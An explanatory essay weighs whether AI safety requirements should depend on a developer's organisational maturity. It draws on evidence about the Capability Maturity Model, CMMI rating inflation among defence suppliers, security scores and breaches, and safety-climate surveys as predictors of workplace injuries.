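# Should safety requirements depend on how organisationally mature the AI developer is?

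## What does it mean to call an AI developer mature?

Organisational maturity is the degree to which an organisation defines, follows, measures and improves the practices that affect safety. The idea grew out of quality control in manufacturing and reached software in the 1980s, when the US Defense Department wanted a way to identify dependable contractors. Consultants and researchers have since built maturity models for many fields, including AI. These models rate an organisation by the practices it has in place, usually on a five-level scale.

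An AI regulator has to decide whether to treat mature and immature developers differently. Suppose two companies have trained equally capable models that could do equal damage. At the first, staff test every model by a written procedure before release, and engineers log each failure and trace its cause. At the second, a few very good engineers test whatever they have time to test, and the company loses what they know when they quit. The regulator could hold both companies to the same requirements. It could ask more of the second, which seems more likely to cause harm, or ask less, because the second has no safety department and might be unable to handle the paperwork. It could also keep the requirements the same but visit the second company more often. Every option except equal treatment assumes that somebody can measure how well a company is run. Asking more of the second company or visiting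 it more often also assumes that the measurement helps predict accidents.

### The Capability Maturity Model

The best-known maturity model, the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), began as a response to late defence software. Watts Humphrey (1992), in *Introduction to Software Process Improvement*, cited an unpublished review of 17 major defence software contracts in which the average schedule was 28 months, the average overrun was 20 months, and no project finished on time. In 1982 the Defense Department set up a task force on its software problems, which led to the founding of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in 1984. In 1986 the Air Force asked the institute for a consistent way to identify capable contractors. Humphrey had just arrived from IBM, where he and his colleagues had adapted a five-stage grid by the quality-management writer Philip Crosby. The institute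 worked with the research corporation MITRE to turn the scheme into a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a formal procedure for estimating the size of software. The full CMM followed in 1991.

The Software Engineering Institute's *Capability Maturity Model* (1993), the revised version, opens with a contrast between two kinds of organisation. People in an immature one improvise. Even if a written process exists, nobody enforces it, and when a project falls behind schedule the reviews and tests are often the first things to go. In a mature one the process survives both the deadline and the departure of whoever designed it. Between the two the institute placed five levels:

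| Level | Name in 1993 | How the organisation works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Results depend on individuals | In a crisis, teams drop the plan and go back to coding and testing |
| 2 | Repeatable | Each project has basic controls | Staff estimate the size of the software by a documented procedure |
| 3 | Defined | Projects adapt one standard process | Colleagues review each other's work to catch defects early |
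| 4 | Managed | Managers set numerical quality goals | A company-wide database collects measurements from every project |
| 5 | Optimizing | Staff use the data to improve the process | Teams trace the causes of defects and change the process to stop them recurring |

Levels 2 to 5 contain 18 "key process areas", and an organisation reaches a level only by meeting every goal of every area at that level. A company with excellent peer review but no control over changes to its code therefore stays at level 1, because change control belongs to level 2. The scale is also ordinal, meaning that the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them, so moving from level 1 to 2 may not bring as much improvement as moving from 3 to 4.

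In outline, an appraisal under the CMM began by training a team of experienced software professionals in the model. People at the site filled in a questionnaire, and the team tallied their answers to see which areas needed a closer look. The team then visited the site, interviewed staff, read documents and judged whether the site met the goals for each area. No judgement rested on the questionnaire alone. Where the site worked differently from the practices in the model, the team had to decide whether the alternative did the job and write down its reasons. At the end, the team produced a list of strengths and weaknesses and a profile showing which areas the site satisfied.

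Companies used this procedure on themselves, and government buyers used it on companies. In a self-assessment, most of the team came from the company's own staff, the team typically interviewed 50 or more people, and the results stayed confidential. In an outside evaluation, the buyer's team inspected firms bidding for a contract, so the firms had a reason to make themselves look better than they were. Humphrey thought faking was impractical because a well-run project leaves records of approvals and committee minutes that a badly run one cannot produce, and he reported that evaluators had quickly caught the few who tried. However, he was judging his own method, gave no figures, and wrote before AI could quickly generate years of plausible committee minutes.

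A maturity scale is also little help to an authority that wants to sort firms if nearly all of them are at the bottom, which was a problem in Humphrey's early results. By January 1992 the institute had data from 59 software sites, most of them with ties to the institute. The majority of responses described projects at level 1, and no site had reached level 4 or 5.

The CMM's successor is Capability Maturity Model Integration, or CMMI. The Defense Department again paid for the work, and the Software Engineering Institute's *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), Version 1.1* (2001) extended the scheme from software to systems engineering. The professional association ISACA now owns CMMI, and its licensed partners lead the appraisals. "Managed" was level 4 in 1993 but is level 2 on the current scale, according to the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Levels of Capability and Performance*. The current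 scale also has a level 0 for organisations whose work may not get finished.

An AI edition of CMMI came out in 2026. According to ISACA's *CMMI Institute Launches New AI Maturity AIM Model*, it adds AI material to all 31 of CMMI's practice areas and groups them under eight domains, including safety. IBM Consulting sponsored the working group that wrote the material and was also one of three organisations appraised in the pilot. ISACA sells the product mainly on return on investment, though it lists checking regulatory compliance among the uses. Its announcement contains no data on accidents.

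### Safety culture and safety climate

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine how much weight safety gets when it competes with other aims. A company can have an excellent release checklist and still have a weak safety culture if its managers make clear that the launch date comes first. The nuclear industry did much to establish the term. In 1991 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divided safety culture into what it requires of an organisation's policies, what it requires of managers (for instance, how they reward and punish), and how individuals respond.

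It is doubtful that anyone can create a safety culture by ordering it. In *Perspectives on Safety Culture*, Glendon and Stanton describe the view that all the members of an organisation create its culture and no group owns it. On that view, managers who try to change a culture quickly will probably fail. A regulator would presumably do worse, because it is outside the organisation.

Culture is also hard to observe, so researchers usually settle for measuring safety climate, which is what employees say in surveys about the priority of safety at a given time. The review *Do large-scale hospital- and system-wide interventions improve patient outcomes* describes a widely used American hospital questionnaire that covers ten subjects, including staffing, teamwork, openness of communication and whether people get punished for errors. Results from a single survey can mislead. At one children's hospital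 in the review, scores fell in the first year of a safety improvement programme and rose afterwards, so a regulator who looked only at the first year would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Several industries also rank cultures on a ladder, commonly with five rungs: pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. The ladder grew from an earlier set of three types, which, according to *The "Transparency for Safety" Triangle*, concerned how organisations deal with information about safety. Suppose a tester at an AI company finds that a new model gives real help with a dangerous task. In a pathological company, where the main worry is "not to get caught by the regulator" (CAUL OER Collective, *Moving up the Culture Ladder*), her manager keeps the finding out of the report. A reactive company acts once somebody has misused the model. A calculative company logs the finding and passes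 it up the proper channel, perhaps too slowly. A proactive company has already asked its staff to look for such problems. In a generative company, the news goes straight to whoever can use it, and other teams check their own models the same day.

The ladder and the CMM overlap only in part. CMM level 3 or 4 mostly requires documentation, standard procedure and measurement, all of which a company on the calculative rung can have. A company could therefore score highly on a maturity appraisal even if bad news still travels slowly within it.

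### What an AI maturity score measures

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) applied the five-level scheme to AI in a survey of senior executives at 1,000 organisations, conducted in February and March 2024. It defines "responsible AI" as attention to reliability, privacy, security, fairness and several related concerns. The companies surveyed build, sell or only use AI, so the sample is far broader than the few firms that train the most powerful models. Of the respondents, 88% thought those few firms were responsible for reducing the risks of generative AI.

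Each company received two scores out of 100. The organisational score covers governance and is the average of the executive's answers on topics such as risk identification. On that topic, the executive chose among five descriptions, ranging from no real approach (0 points), through a structured approach that the company has defined or is rolling out (50), to a fully working one with resources set aside for anticipating new risks (100). The operational score covers concrete safeguards, such as red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A safeguard earned 100 points if the company required it for all relevant systems and 0 otherwise, and the researchers averaged these points across the safeguards for the risks that the company itself had called relevant. On both scales, level 2 begins at 12.5 points, level 3 at 37.5, level 4 at 62.5 and level 5 at 87.5.

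A company that picks the fourth of five descriptions on every governance question scores 75, which is level 4. If the same company has three of its ten relevant safeguards fully in place and is rolling out the other seven, its operational score is 30, which is level 2.

Gaps of this kind were common. Nine per cent of the companies reached level 5 on the organisational scale and 0.8% on the operational one, and none reached it on both. Reuel and colleagues read this as a gap between planning and execution, and warn that companies may look better prepared than they are. That is plausible, but some of the gap must come from the scoring, since half-finished work earns points on one scale and nothing on the other. Companies may also get lower operational scores for being candid about their risks. Those that named more risks scored slightly lower, by about 0.65 points for each extra risk. The researchers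 suggest that a larger number of risks is harder to manage, but companies that name fewer risks may also be asked about fewer safeguards.

Both scores measure practices, not outcomes. Reuel and colleagues asked whether a company tracks and reports negative incidents, but not how many it had. A company could score 100 in a year when its systems hurt many people. The executives also rated their own companies, and the researchers list the wish to give socially acceptable answers among the survey's biases.

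### What maturity is not

Revenue and headcount are poor substitutes for a company's maturity, though regulators can look them up far more easily. Every company in the survey took in roughly $500 million a year or more, yet 7% of them scored zero on operational maturity and a few reached the top level. Headcount also misleads because maturity can vary within a company. Humphrey's evaluators rated the site that would do the work, and he noted that process quality can vary between projects and even within one. A corporation with 100,000 employees and excellent procedures in its main business could do its AI research in a badly run laboratory.

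A developer's age is some evidence of its maturity. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model, Version 1.1*, expected software organisations to need ten years or more to build a mature process, which is longer than many AI companies have existed. But an old company can still be immature. At level 1, the model's lowest, good discipline may depend on one forceful manager and disappear when that manager leaves. The Software Engineering Institute also warned that a radical change of technology can pull a project's results below what the organisation normally achieves, and a forty-year-old software firm training its first large model is making such a change.

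Maturity is hardest to distinguish from the ability of a developer's models, partly because the word "capability" has two meanings. In the CMM literature, it means the range of results that an organisation can expect from its process, whereas in AI it means what a model can do. Paulk and colleagues observed that level 1 organisations frequently make products that work, though late and over budget, thanks to the "competence and heroics" of their people. A small group of brilliant researchers could produce a leading model the same way. A company can also follow its process faithfully and build something mediocre, since the CMM does not cover expertise in a particular field or the hiring of competent staff.

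### What a regulator can vary

A regulator who wants to treat developers differently can vary the duty, the freedom of method or the scrutiny. The duty is what the law requires a developer to do or achieve. Freedom of method is how much choice the developer has in how to meet the duty. Scrutiny is how often and how closely an authority checks.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set limits on certain risks and that developers supply the evidence that they stay below them. One of its illustrative limits is a 1-in-100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major global security risk. A regulator could hold both of the companies described at the start to that limit but check them differently. It might let the well-run company design and defend its own tests, while the badly run one works through the regulator's fixed list. Or it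 might let both design their own tests but inspect the badly run one every month instead of every year. Neither arrangement permits either company to impose more risk on the public. Relaxing the limit to 1 in 10,000 for the badly run company would change its duty and let it impose more risk on people outside the company.

In practice, duty and method can be hard to tell apart. Appointing a safety officer, for example, is a duty under a statute that requires one but only a method under a statute that requires few accidents. A rule can also take maturity into account without setting a maturity level. Wasil and colleagues include safety culture, information security and emergency response in the evidence that a developer could offer. Under such a rule, every developer has the same duty, but a badly run developer has more trouble proving compliance.

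### Testing whether a score predicts anything

An incident is an event in which a system causes harm or nearly does. Exposure is the amount of activity in which incidents could occur, such as hours worked, patients treated or conversations with a model. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. A score has predictive validity to the degree that it predicts outcomes measured later. Predictive validity is the test for both CMM levels, which researchers have compared with software defects, and the grades that outside groups now give AI companies.

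Suppose that appraisers rate four imaginary developers in January, and a regulator counts their incidents over the next twelve months:

| Developer | Maturity level in January | Incidents | Conversations (millions) | Incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.2 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 20 | 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |

Ranked by incidents per conversation, the developers fall in the order their maturity levels predict, except that B and C are swapped. The rank correlation between level and rate is −0.8, where −1 would mean that a higher level always came with a lower rate and 0 would mean no relation. Raw counts make maturity look harmful because A had four times as many incidents as D, but A also handled twelve times as many conversations, so its rate is a third of D's.

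This is weak evidence because it covers only four developers. Four developers can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those orders match the prediction at least this well, so a score with no predictive value would do as well one time in six. Only a few companies train the most powerful AI models, and any study confined to them will have the same problem.

The incident counts also depend on maturity. A developer that keeps good logs, and whose staff are not afraid to report problems, will record incidents that a careless developer never notices. If D had logged only one of its three incidents, its rate would have been 0.2, the same as A's.

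## Does process maturity predict fewer software failures?

Software companies have used maturity levels since the late 1980s, and studies within individual companies have usually linked higher levels to better software. Projects at higher CMM levels have had fewer defects, and at one firm the remaining defects were less often severe. But a regulator needs to know whether one company will cause more harm than another next year, and there is little evidence on whether maturity levels predict that. The US Defense Department also found suppliers working below their rated level once ratings helped them win contracts.

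Nearly all of this research counts defects, which are flaws in a program's specification, design or code that keep it from doing its job. Testers catch many defects before anyone relies on the program, and many of the rest are only a nuisance, so a low defect count is at best indirect evidence of few incidents.

### Motorola's 34 projects

Diaz and Sligo (1997), in *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola*, compared software projects at different CMM levels. The 34 projects came from the Motorola division that built electronics for the US government. They measured defects per million "assembly-equivalent" lines, a unit that adjusts for the programming language, and compared each project's speed with that of a similar older project.

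| Level | Projects | Defects per million lines | Ratio to the next level up | Speed (older project = 1) | Productivity (level 2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | no figure | – | 1.0 | no figure |
| 2 | 9 | 890 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 411 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 205 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 9 | 126 | – | 7.8 | 2.8 |

Diaz and Sligo wrote that defects halve with each level, and concluded that a level 2 project has eight times as many as a level 5 project. The actual ratio is 890 to 126, or about 7. A typical project of 100,000 lines of source code would have 445 defects at level 2 and 63 at level 5.

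The difference is large, but the teams rated themselves. Every quarter, each team scored its own activities from 1 to 10, and to reach a level it needed an average of at least 7 in every process area the level required. A team that finds few defects in its code will probably score its own peer reviews generously, so the low defect counts may be partly a cause of the high ratings rather than a result of them.

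Motorola's definition of a defect also favoured the higher levels. The company called a design mistake an error if a colleague caught it during design, and a defect only if it remained in a later phase, such as coding. Level 3 requires peer review, so a level 3 team should have fewer defects on this definition even if its engineers make as many mistakes. Early detection is useful because late repairs cost more. But Diaz and Sligo gave no figures for defects that customers found after delivery.

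Many of the projects were also unfinished. Motorola adjusted for this by counting only the completed part of each program, but that correction fails if most defects are found during testing at the end. The division had recently been trying to start all new projects at level 5, so the level 5 projects may have had few reported defects partly because they were newer.

While using the CMM, Motorola was also running Six Sigma, a company-wide campaign to reduce defects, and another campaign to develop products ten times faster. Diaz and Sligo, both chief software engineers at Motorola, acknowledged that these programmes deserved some of the credit.

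Level 3 projects had fewer than half the defects of level 2 projects, but they were slower and less productive. Diaz and Sligo attribute the slowdown to the number of new procedures that staff had to learn at once. A regulator that pushes immature developers to reach a higher level should probably expect a similar dip in speed and productivity.

### One system, from level 1 to level 5

Academic researchers later got access to better data. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 software products from one large IT firm and found that products developed with more mature processes had higher quality. The additional procedures took time and labour, but the better quality saved more of both, so on balance the more mature projects finished sooner with less work.

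A firm might reduce its defect count by removing the easy defects and leaving the dangerous ones. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2012) investigated this in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, using 7,545 defects from one inventory-management system. One firm built the system's 7.7 million lines of code for one customer over twenty years. During that time, the firm rose from maturity level 1 to level 5, though it fell from level 3 to level 2 in the thirteenth year. Appraisers from outside the site set the levels, and the firm and its customer checked each other's defect reports. The customer's users reported 1,355 of the defects after the software went into use.

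The researchers called a defect severe if it crashed the program or broke an important function, and minor if it caused a small error or a cosmetic flaw. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely a defect was to be severe at each CMM level. In the table, "complex" work is half a standard deviation above average complexity, and "simple" work is half a standard deviation below.

| Kind of work | Severe share before release: level 1 | Level 5 | Severe share in use: level 1 | Level 5 |
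|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 65.84% | 45.38% | 82.99% | 17.39% |
| Simple | 61.33% | 60.19% | 76.69% | 36.87% |
| Clear requirements | 64.00% | 46.62% | 77.84% | 23.63% |
| Ambiguous requirements | 63.21% | 58.98% | 82.01% | 28.92% |

Before release, maturity made a big difference to complex work and almost none to simple work. It also helped large projects, where the severe share fell from 68.85% to 44.26%, but not small ones, where it rose slightly. This makes sense, since a few people writing a simple program can keep track of it without a formal process. Training and releasing a leading AI model is large and complex work, so this evidence suggests it would gain from a mature process.

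Process maturity helped less when requirements were ambiguous. Harter and colleagues used ratings of how ambiguous the customer's requirements were, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant vague, incomplete and changing fast. Moving from maturity level 1 to level 5 cut the share of pre-release defects that were severe by about 17 percentage points when requirements were clear, but by about 4 points when they were ambiguous.

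Reviewers and testers need a specification to compare the software with. An inventory program either subtracts the right number of boxes or it doesn't, but nobody has specified in comparable detail how a chatbot should respond when a stranger asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Some askers want to avoid an accident and a few want to cause one, so two careful reviewers could follow the same procedure and still disagree about whether an answer is a defect. If the pattern in the inventory system carries over, we can infer less from a high maturity level about the maker of a general-purpose AI model than about a company that writes payroll software.

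However, ambiguity made almost no difference to the defects that users found. The share of these that were severe fell by more than 50 percentage points whether or not the requirements were clear. Harter and colleagues suggest that quality built in early carries through to later stages and outweighs the effect of ambiguity. This explanation is a guess, but even if it is wrong, the data support the pessimistic conclusion only for defects found before release.

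The raw correlations are much weaker than the model's estimates. For defects found before release, the correlation between CMM level and severity was −0.009, practically zero. A relationship appeared only after the model controlled for size, complexity and ambiguity. That adjustment is reasonable, because the firm did more complex work as it matured, and such work should have worse defects. For defects found in use, the raw correlation was −0.15, which is weak but hard to attribute to chance. The level 5 estimates also rest on a minority of the data, since about half of the defects came from work done at or near level 2 or below.

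Time is another possible explanation. The firm's level mostly rose over the years, and over twenty years programmers get better tools and come to know a system well. Harter and colleagues found no significant effect of team experience, staff turnover or team size, but their model has no term for the passage of time.

The share of defects that are severe can also fall without the number of severe defects falling. A team with 66 severe defects and 34 minor ones could bring its severe share down to about 45% by logging another 45 typing errors. Harter and colleagues cite earlier studies in which maturity reduced the total number of defects, so extra minor defects are unlikely to explain the whole fall in the severe share. But they also quote figures from Hewlett-Packard which suggest that the severe share can rise as total defects fall. Nine years into its own improvement programme, the company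 had cut its defect rate sixfold but its critical and serious defects by a factor of only 2.5.

### Comparing one company with another

The Motorola and inventory system cases each cover a single organisation. Researchers had good reason to study one firm at a time, because everyone within it counts defects the same way and works under the same management. But an AI regulator has to compare firms that differ in both respects.

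El Emam and Goldenson (1999), in *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments*, surveyed the research available at the time, including studies of many companies. Goldenson worked at the Software Engineering Institute, which had created the CMM. Their review was favourable overall. They found that higher-rated organisations and projects tended to perform better, but stated that none of the studies had shown that maturity caused the improvement.

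The two reviewers, El Emam and Goldenson, compared maturity assessments with an earlier theory of organisational growth. In 1973 Nolan used the computing budgets of three firms to propose that every computing department grows through the same four stages. The idea entered the textbooks, but when other researchers finally tested it, most of its predictions failed. The reviewers thought maturity assessments had done better, though they conceded that companies had adopted the CMM well before there was much evidence for it.

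Failed improvement programmes rarely get into the data, because companies are unlikely to write articles about them. Immature companies also often have no records to share, because good record-keeping is part of maturity. Diaz and Sligo, for example, had no defect figure for Motorola's level 1 projects, yet level 1 is where a regulator looking for dangerous developers would start.

The software consultant Capers Jones tried to work around the missing records. He reported 90% fewer defects at the top of his own seven-level scale than at the bottom. But according to El Emam and Goldenson, his staff asked project teams to reconstruct missing effort data from memory, and estimated defects at companies that did not count them by extrapolating from similar companies that did.

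Researchers studying many companies generally had to rely on opinions. In one survey, people at organisations with higher CMM ratings were more likely to call their product quality, productivity and staff morale good or excellent. They may well have been right, but they knew their organisation's rating, which could have influenced their answers. More objective data came from US Air Force contracts with several contractors, where more mature projects came closer to their planned cost and schedule. That is of little use to a regulator worried about harm to the public, because a dangerous product can be on time and within budget. A study of 15 projects at a single company found results in the expected direction, but they were not strong evidence.

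It is also unclear whether the findings apply to small organisations. Studies based on a rival international standard found a link between well-run processes and project performance mainly in organisations with more than 50 IT staff. Other researchers found that size made no difference, and one study found that standard procedures helped small organisations but not large ones. The research is therefore least informative about small developers, such as an AI laboratory with 40 employees.

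Individual ability also complicates the comparison. El Emam and Goldenson cite research linking the lead architect's skill to the quality of the requirements work, and they note that few studies of maturity had adjusted for factors like this. If good engineers prefer to work at well-run companies, some of the apparent effect of process comes from hiring better engineers.

The reviewers found that when independent teams rated the same organisation under the international standard, at least three-quarters of the ratings were consistent enough for practical use, though inexperienced assessors did worse. A regulator could therefore hope to get much the same score from two competent teams, but their agreement would not show that the score predicts software failures.

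The reviewers also saw signs of diminishing returns in two of the studies, where companies gained most from their first improvements. The shrinking ratios at Motorola fit that pattern. If the pattern holds generally, a regulator has more reason to separate the worst-run developers from the rest than to distinguish level 4 from level 5. But checking whether it does would require the missing level 1 data.

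Even if process maturity reliably predicted defects, it would not reliably predict harm. In August 2003, a flaw in General Electric's energy-management software disabled an alarm system at a control centre in Ohio. Operators responded late, and a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States. A defect database would count that flaw as one severe defect, just like a crash in a stock-control program. Harm depends on where people use the software and what else goes wrong at the same time, and a developer's process gives it limited control over either.

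### Do security scores predict breaches?

Cybersecurity should allow a better test, because breaches have victims and are common enough to study. The question gained some urgency after a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, when the White House told organisations to attest that they followed secure development practices. But in much of the available data, organisations with better scores appear to have more security problems.

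*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether security practices predict how many vulnerabilities outsiders report in open-source packages, which are pieces of software that other programmers build into their own. An automated tool called Scorecard had given each package up to 10 points for each of 15 practices, such as reviewing code before accepting it. These scores accounted for only 9% to 12% of the variation in the number of reported vulnerabilities, and packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities.

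The most likely reason is that popular packages get more attention. Thousands of companies may depend on one, so its maintainers take more care and many more outsiders look for flaws in it. An abandoned package may have many flaws that nobody has looked for. Zahan and colleagues mention other possible causes, including scarce data on vulnerabilities and delays in discovering them. The scores are also crude. For example, a package passes the security policy check if it contains a file with the right name, regardless of the file's contents.

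The same pattern appears among large companies. S&P Global (2026), a financial data firm, scored the information security programmes of 11,765 public companies. On average, companies that disclosed at least one breach scored higher than those that reported having none, and companies that disclosed nothing about breaches scored lowest. This does not show that security programmes lead to breaches. S&P Global based its scores on what companies publish and gave no points for missing information, so a secretive company scored badly however good its defences were. A company also has to notice a breach before it can disclose one.

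Timing is also a problem. If hackers break into a company in March and its directors pay for new defences in April, a survey in December will find both strong security and a recent breach. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, give this as the reason why security spending often accompanies more incidents. They knew of no earlier econometric evidence that such spending makes an incident less likely. Using a survey of Israeli firms and a method designed to remove the reverse effect, they found that basic precautions did lower the risk. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, likewise warn that simple statistical comparisons of security and harm produce spurious results.

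So a positive correlation between security scores and breaches shows neither that the scores are worthless nor that they work. None of these researchers rated companies on a maturity scale and then counted their breaches over the following years, which a test of predictive validity requires. An AI regulator that compared developers' maturity scores with their reported incidents would face the same problems of attention, disclosure and timing, with far fewer companies to study.

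### When ratings helped win contracts

Most of the favourable evidence comes from companies that used maturity levels to improve their own work. A legal requirement would give companies a different reason to want a high rating, and the Defense Department's experience with CMMI, the CMM's successor, gives some idea of the effect.

The department never had a policy of requiring a CMMI level from its suppliers. Many of its procurement programmes asked bidders for one anyway, according to *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues, 2007), an article written mainly by defence officials. Suppliers advertised their levels in marketing material and bids. By then the department had begun to notice that some suppliers did not work the way their ratings implied.

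In September 2005, government and industry representatives held a workshop on the problem. *DoD and CMMI* (Schaeffer, 2005), a set of slides by the department's director of systems engineering, lists their findings. Projects were running at lower maturity levels than their companies had earned and advertised. Appraisers had looked at small samples of projects, and the people and processes they examined were not necessarily the ones used on the contract that the rating helped to win. Companies tended to lower their standards once they had the level they wanted. Schaeffer also warns that a company may stop improving when it reaches the level its customers expect.

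A government team confirmed the problems in the spring of 2006. The agency that oversees defence contracts then collected its own information, which also showed a mismatch between ratings and performance. The officials did not publish how many suppliers fell short or by how much, so the size of the problem is unknown. It is also unclear how much of it was deliberate, since a company that loses a few key managers can fall below its rating unintentionally.

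A supplier that could show appraisers authentic paperwork from its best projects did not have to fake a good process, which Humphrey had thought hard to do. For example, a company might have 20 projects, five of them excellent, and an appraisal team with time to examine three. The chance that all three come from the excellent five is a little under 1% (5/20 × 4/19 × 3/18) if the team picks at random, but it can be 100% if the company picks.

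The top levels had a similar weakness. Levels 4 and 5 require a company to manage selected processes quantitatively, but appraisers disagreed about how many it had to select. Some companies chose one small process, while others tried to measure everything. A company could therefore earn a high level by measuring something that hardly mattered to its customers.

The department and its industry partners made their repairs in CMMI Version 1.2, which came into use in 2006 and 2007.

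| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| Ratings never expired | A rating lapses after three years |
| Buyers could not tell what the appraisers had examined | The appraiser must disclose the projects examined, the share of all projects they make up and the method of choosing them |
| A company's own employee could lead its appraisal | The lead appraiser must come from outside the company |
| Companies left new projects out of their standard process | Every project must use the process from the start |
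| Appraisers disagreed about levels 4 and 5 | The Software Engineering Institute trains and certifies appraisers for these levels |
| Companies could advertise faulty results | The institute must accept a result before the company may use it in public or in a government bid |

Each repair makes a rating harder to misuse, though some are modest. The independence rule applied only to the team leader, so company employees could still make up the rest of the team. Disclosing the sample lets a buyer spot an unrepresentative one, but only if someone at the buying office reads and understands the statement, and the department had already complained that its own staff lacked the training to do so. Three years is also a long time in AI. Like a safety-climate score, a rating can go out of date, since a developer may release several generations of models and replace much of its staff before the rating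 lapses.

Schaeffer and colleagues also recommended that buyers look at a supplier's score for each process area instead of its overall level. A buyer who cares most about testing can then see how good the supplier's testing is. Similarly, a regulator worried about theft of a model would learn more from an AI developer's information security score than from an average over thirty areas, most of them unrelated to theft.

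It is hard to say whether the repairs worked. Schaeffer and colleagues said the appraisals were much improved, but they wrote in the year the changes took full effect and gave no before-and-after figures. Two years later, auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the department's own efforts to improve how it buys and develops software. GAO's *Information Technology* (2009) reports that neither the Secretary of Defense's office nor the military departments had measured what those efforts achieved, although the department had promoted process maturity for more than twenty years. Major weapons programmes were on average 22 months late in 2008, four months more than five years earlier, and had together overrun their cost estimates by about $296 billion. These figures don't show whether supplier ratings worked, because the auditors were examining the department's management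 and found that many programmes had started with poorly defined requirements.

Congress had meanwhile told the department, in a law passed in December 2002, to give more weight to suppliers' past performance when choosing among them, and GAO found that the department had revised its guidance to do so. A regulator could judge AI developers by their records in the same way. But a new developer has no record, and even an established one has probably never had the kind of rare, very large accident that worries regulators most.

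## Do safety-culture scores predict industrial accidents?

Safety-climate surveys predict workplace injuries only weakly. Researchers can test these surveys more directly than software maturity levels because workplace injuries are common enough to count and employers record them. There is less evidence for more serious accidents. Chemical and nuclear plants with better scores have tended to have fewer small fires, leaks and emergency shutdowns, but the researchers had too few disasters to analyse.

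### How a survey becomes a score

A 2007 survey of a multinational chemical company shows the usual method. In *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014) used the answers of 7,467 employees at 42 sites. Employees rated eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including one that site managers insist on safe working even when the work is behind schedule. The researchers averaged each person's answers, then averaged the people at each site, and compared the site averages with each site's incident rate (incidents per employee). If the score is useful, the two should be negatively correlated.

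A site average is meaningful only if people at the site broadly agree, and here they did. But people at different sites also gave similar answers, and only about 2% of the variation in individual answers came from differences between sites. The average site scored 4.09, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so most sites fell between 3.9 and 4.3. With nearly 180 respondents per site, the researchers could still tell sites apart. A regulator surveying an AI laboratory with 40 employees would find it much harder to distinguish differences this small from chance.

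### Injuries before and after the survey

As with security scores and breaches, the timing of the survey matters. If a machine crushes a worker's hand in March and the company surveys its staff in June, his colleagues will probably rate management lower than they would have in February. The injury would then have caused the low score, which is reverse causation. A correlation that arises this way is of little use to a regulator, who could have read about the injury in the company's records.

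Most research on safety climate has compared scores with accidents that happened before the survey. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, suggest that this is because records of past accidents are available immediately, whereas researchers have to wait for data on later ones.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, show how much it matters whether accidents are counted before or after the safety-climate survey. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined studies regardless of this order, and many of them measured climate and accidents at about the same time. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from studies that counted them afterwards.

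| Meta-analysis | Order | Whose score | Results pooled | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Mixed | Individual workers | 27 | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | Mixed | Groups | 13 | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Injuries first | Individual workers | 32 | −0.16 |
| Beus and colleagues | Injuries first | Groups | 10 | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Survey first | Groups | 11 | −0.24 |

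Correlations are stronger for groups (work teams, sites or whole organisations) than for individuals, probably because averaging cancels out the quirks of individual respondents. It also helps that a group's injury rate depends less on luck than whether one person gets hurt.

The −0.39 that a regulator would most like to quote combines studies of injuries after the survey with studies of injuries before it. The −0.24 comes only from studies that did the survey first, so it is the best estimate of how well a group's score predicts its later injuries. No equivalent figure exists for individuals, because Beus and colleagues found only one study that surveyed individual workers and then counted their injuries.

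Beus and colleagues concluded that injuries predict a group's climate (−0.29) better than climate predicts injuries (−0.24), but it would be safer to say that the two relationships are about equally strong. The difference is small, and each figure rests on about ten results. Before the researchers corrected for the surveys' imprecision, the 95% confidence intervals ran from −0.41 to −0.10 and from −0.37 to −0.07, overlapping almost completely.

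An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke (2006) had found the opposite, with a stronger correlation when the survey came first (−0.33) than when the injuries did (−0.22). Clarke pooled individual-level and group-level studies, which may explain the disagreement. Nearly all the individual-level studies that Beus and colleagues found had counted injuries first, and individual-level correlations are weak. If we pool their injuries-first studies by sample size, regardless of level, the average drops to about −0.16, which is weaker than the −0.24 for survey-first studies and would appear to support Clarke.

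A correlation of −0.24 gives a regulator little help in choosing which companies to inspect. If scores and injury rates both followed bell curves, then of two companies picked at random, the one with the worse score would have the higher injury rate about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of −0.39 would raise the 58% to about 63%. Beus and colleagues also estimated that the true correlation could range from −0.65 in some settings to +0.18 in others, so a good score may predict nothing in some workplaces.

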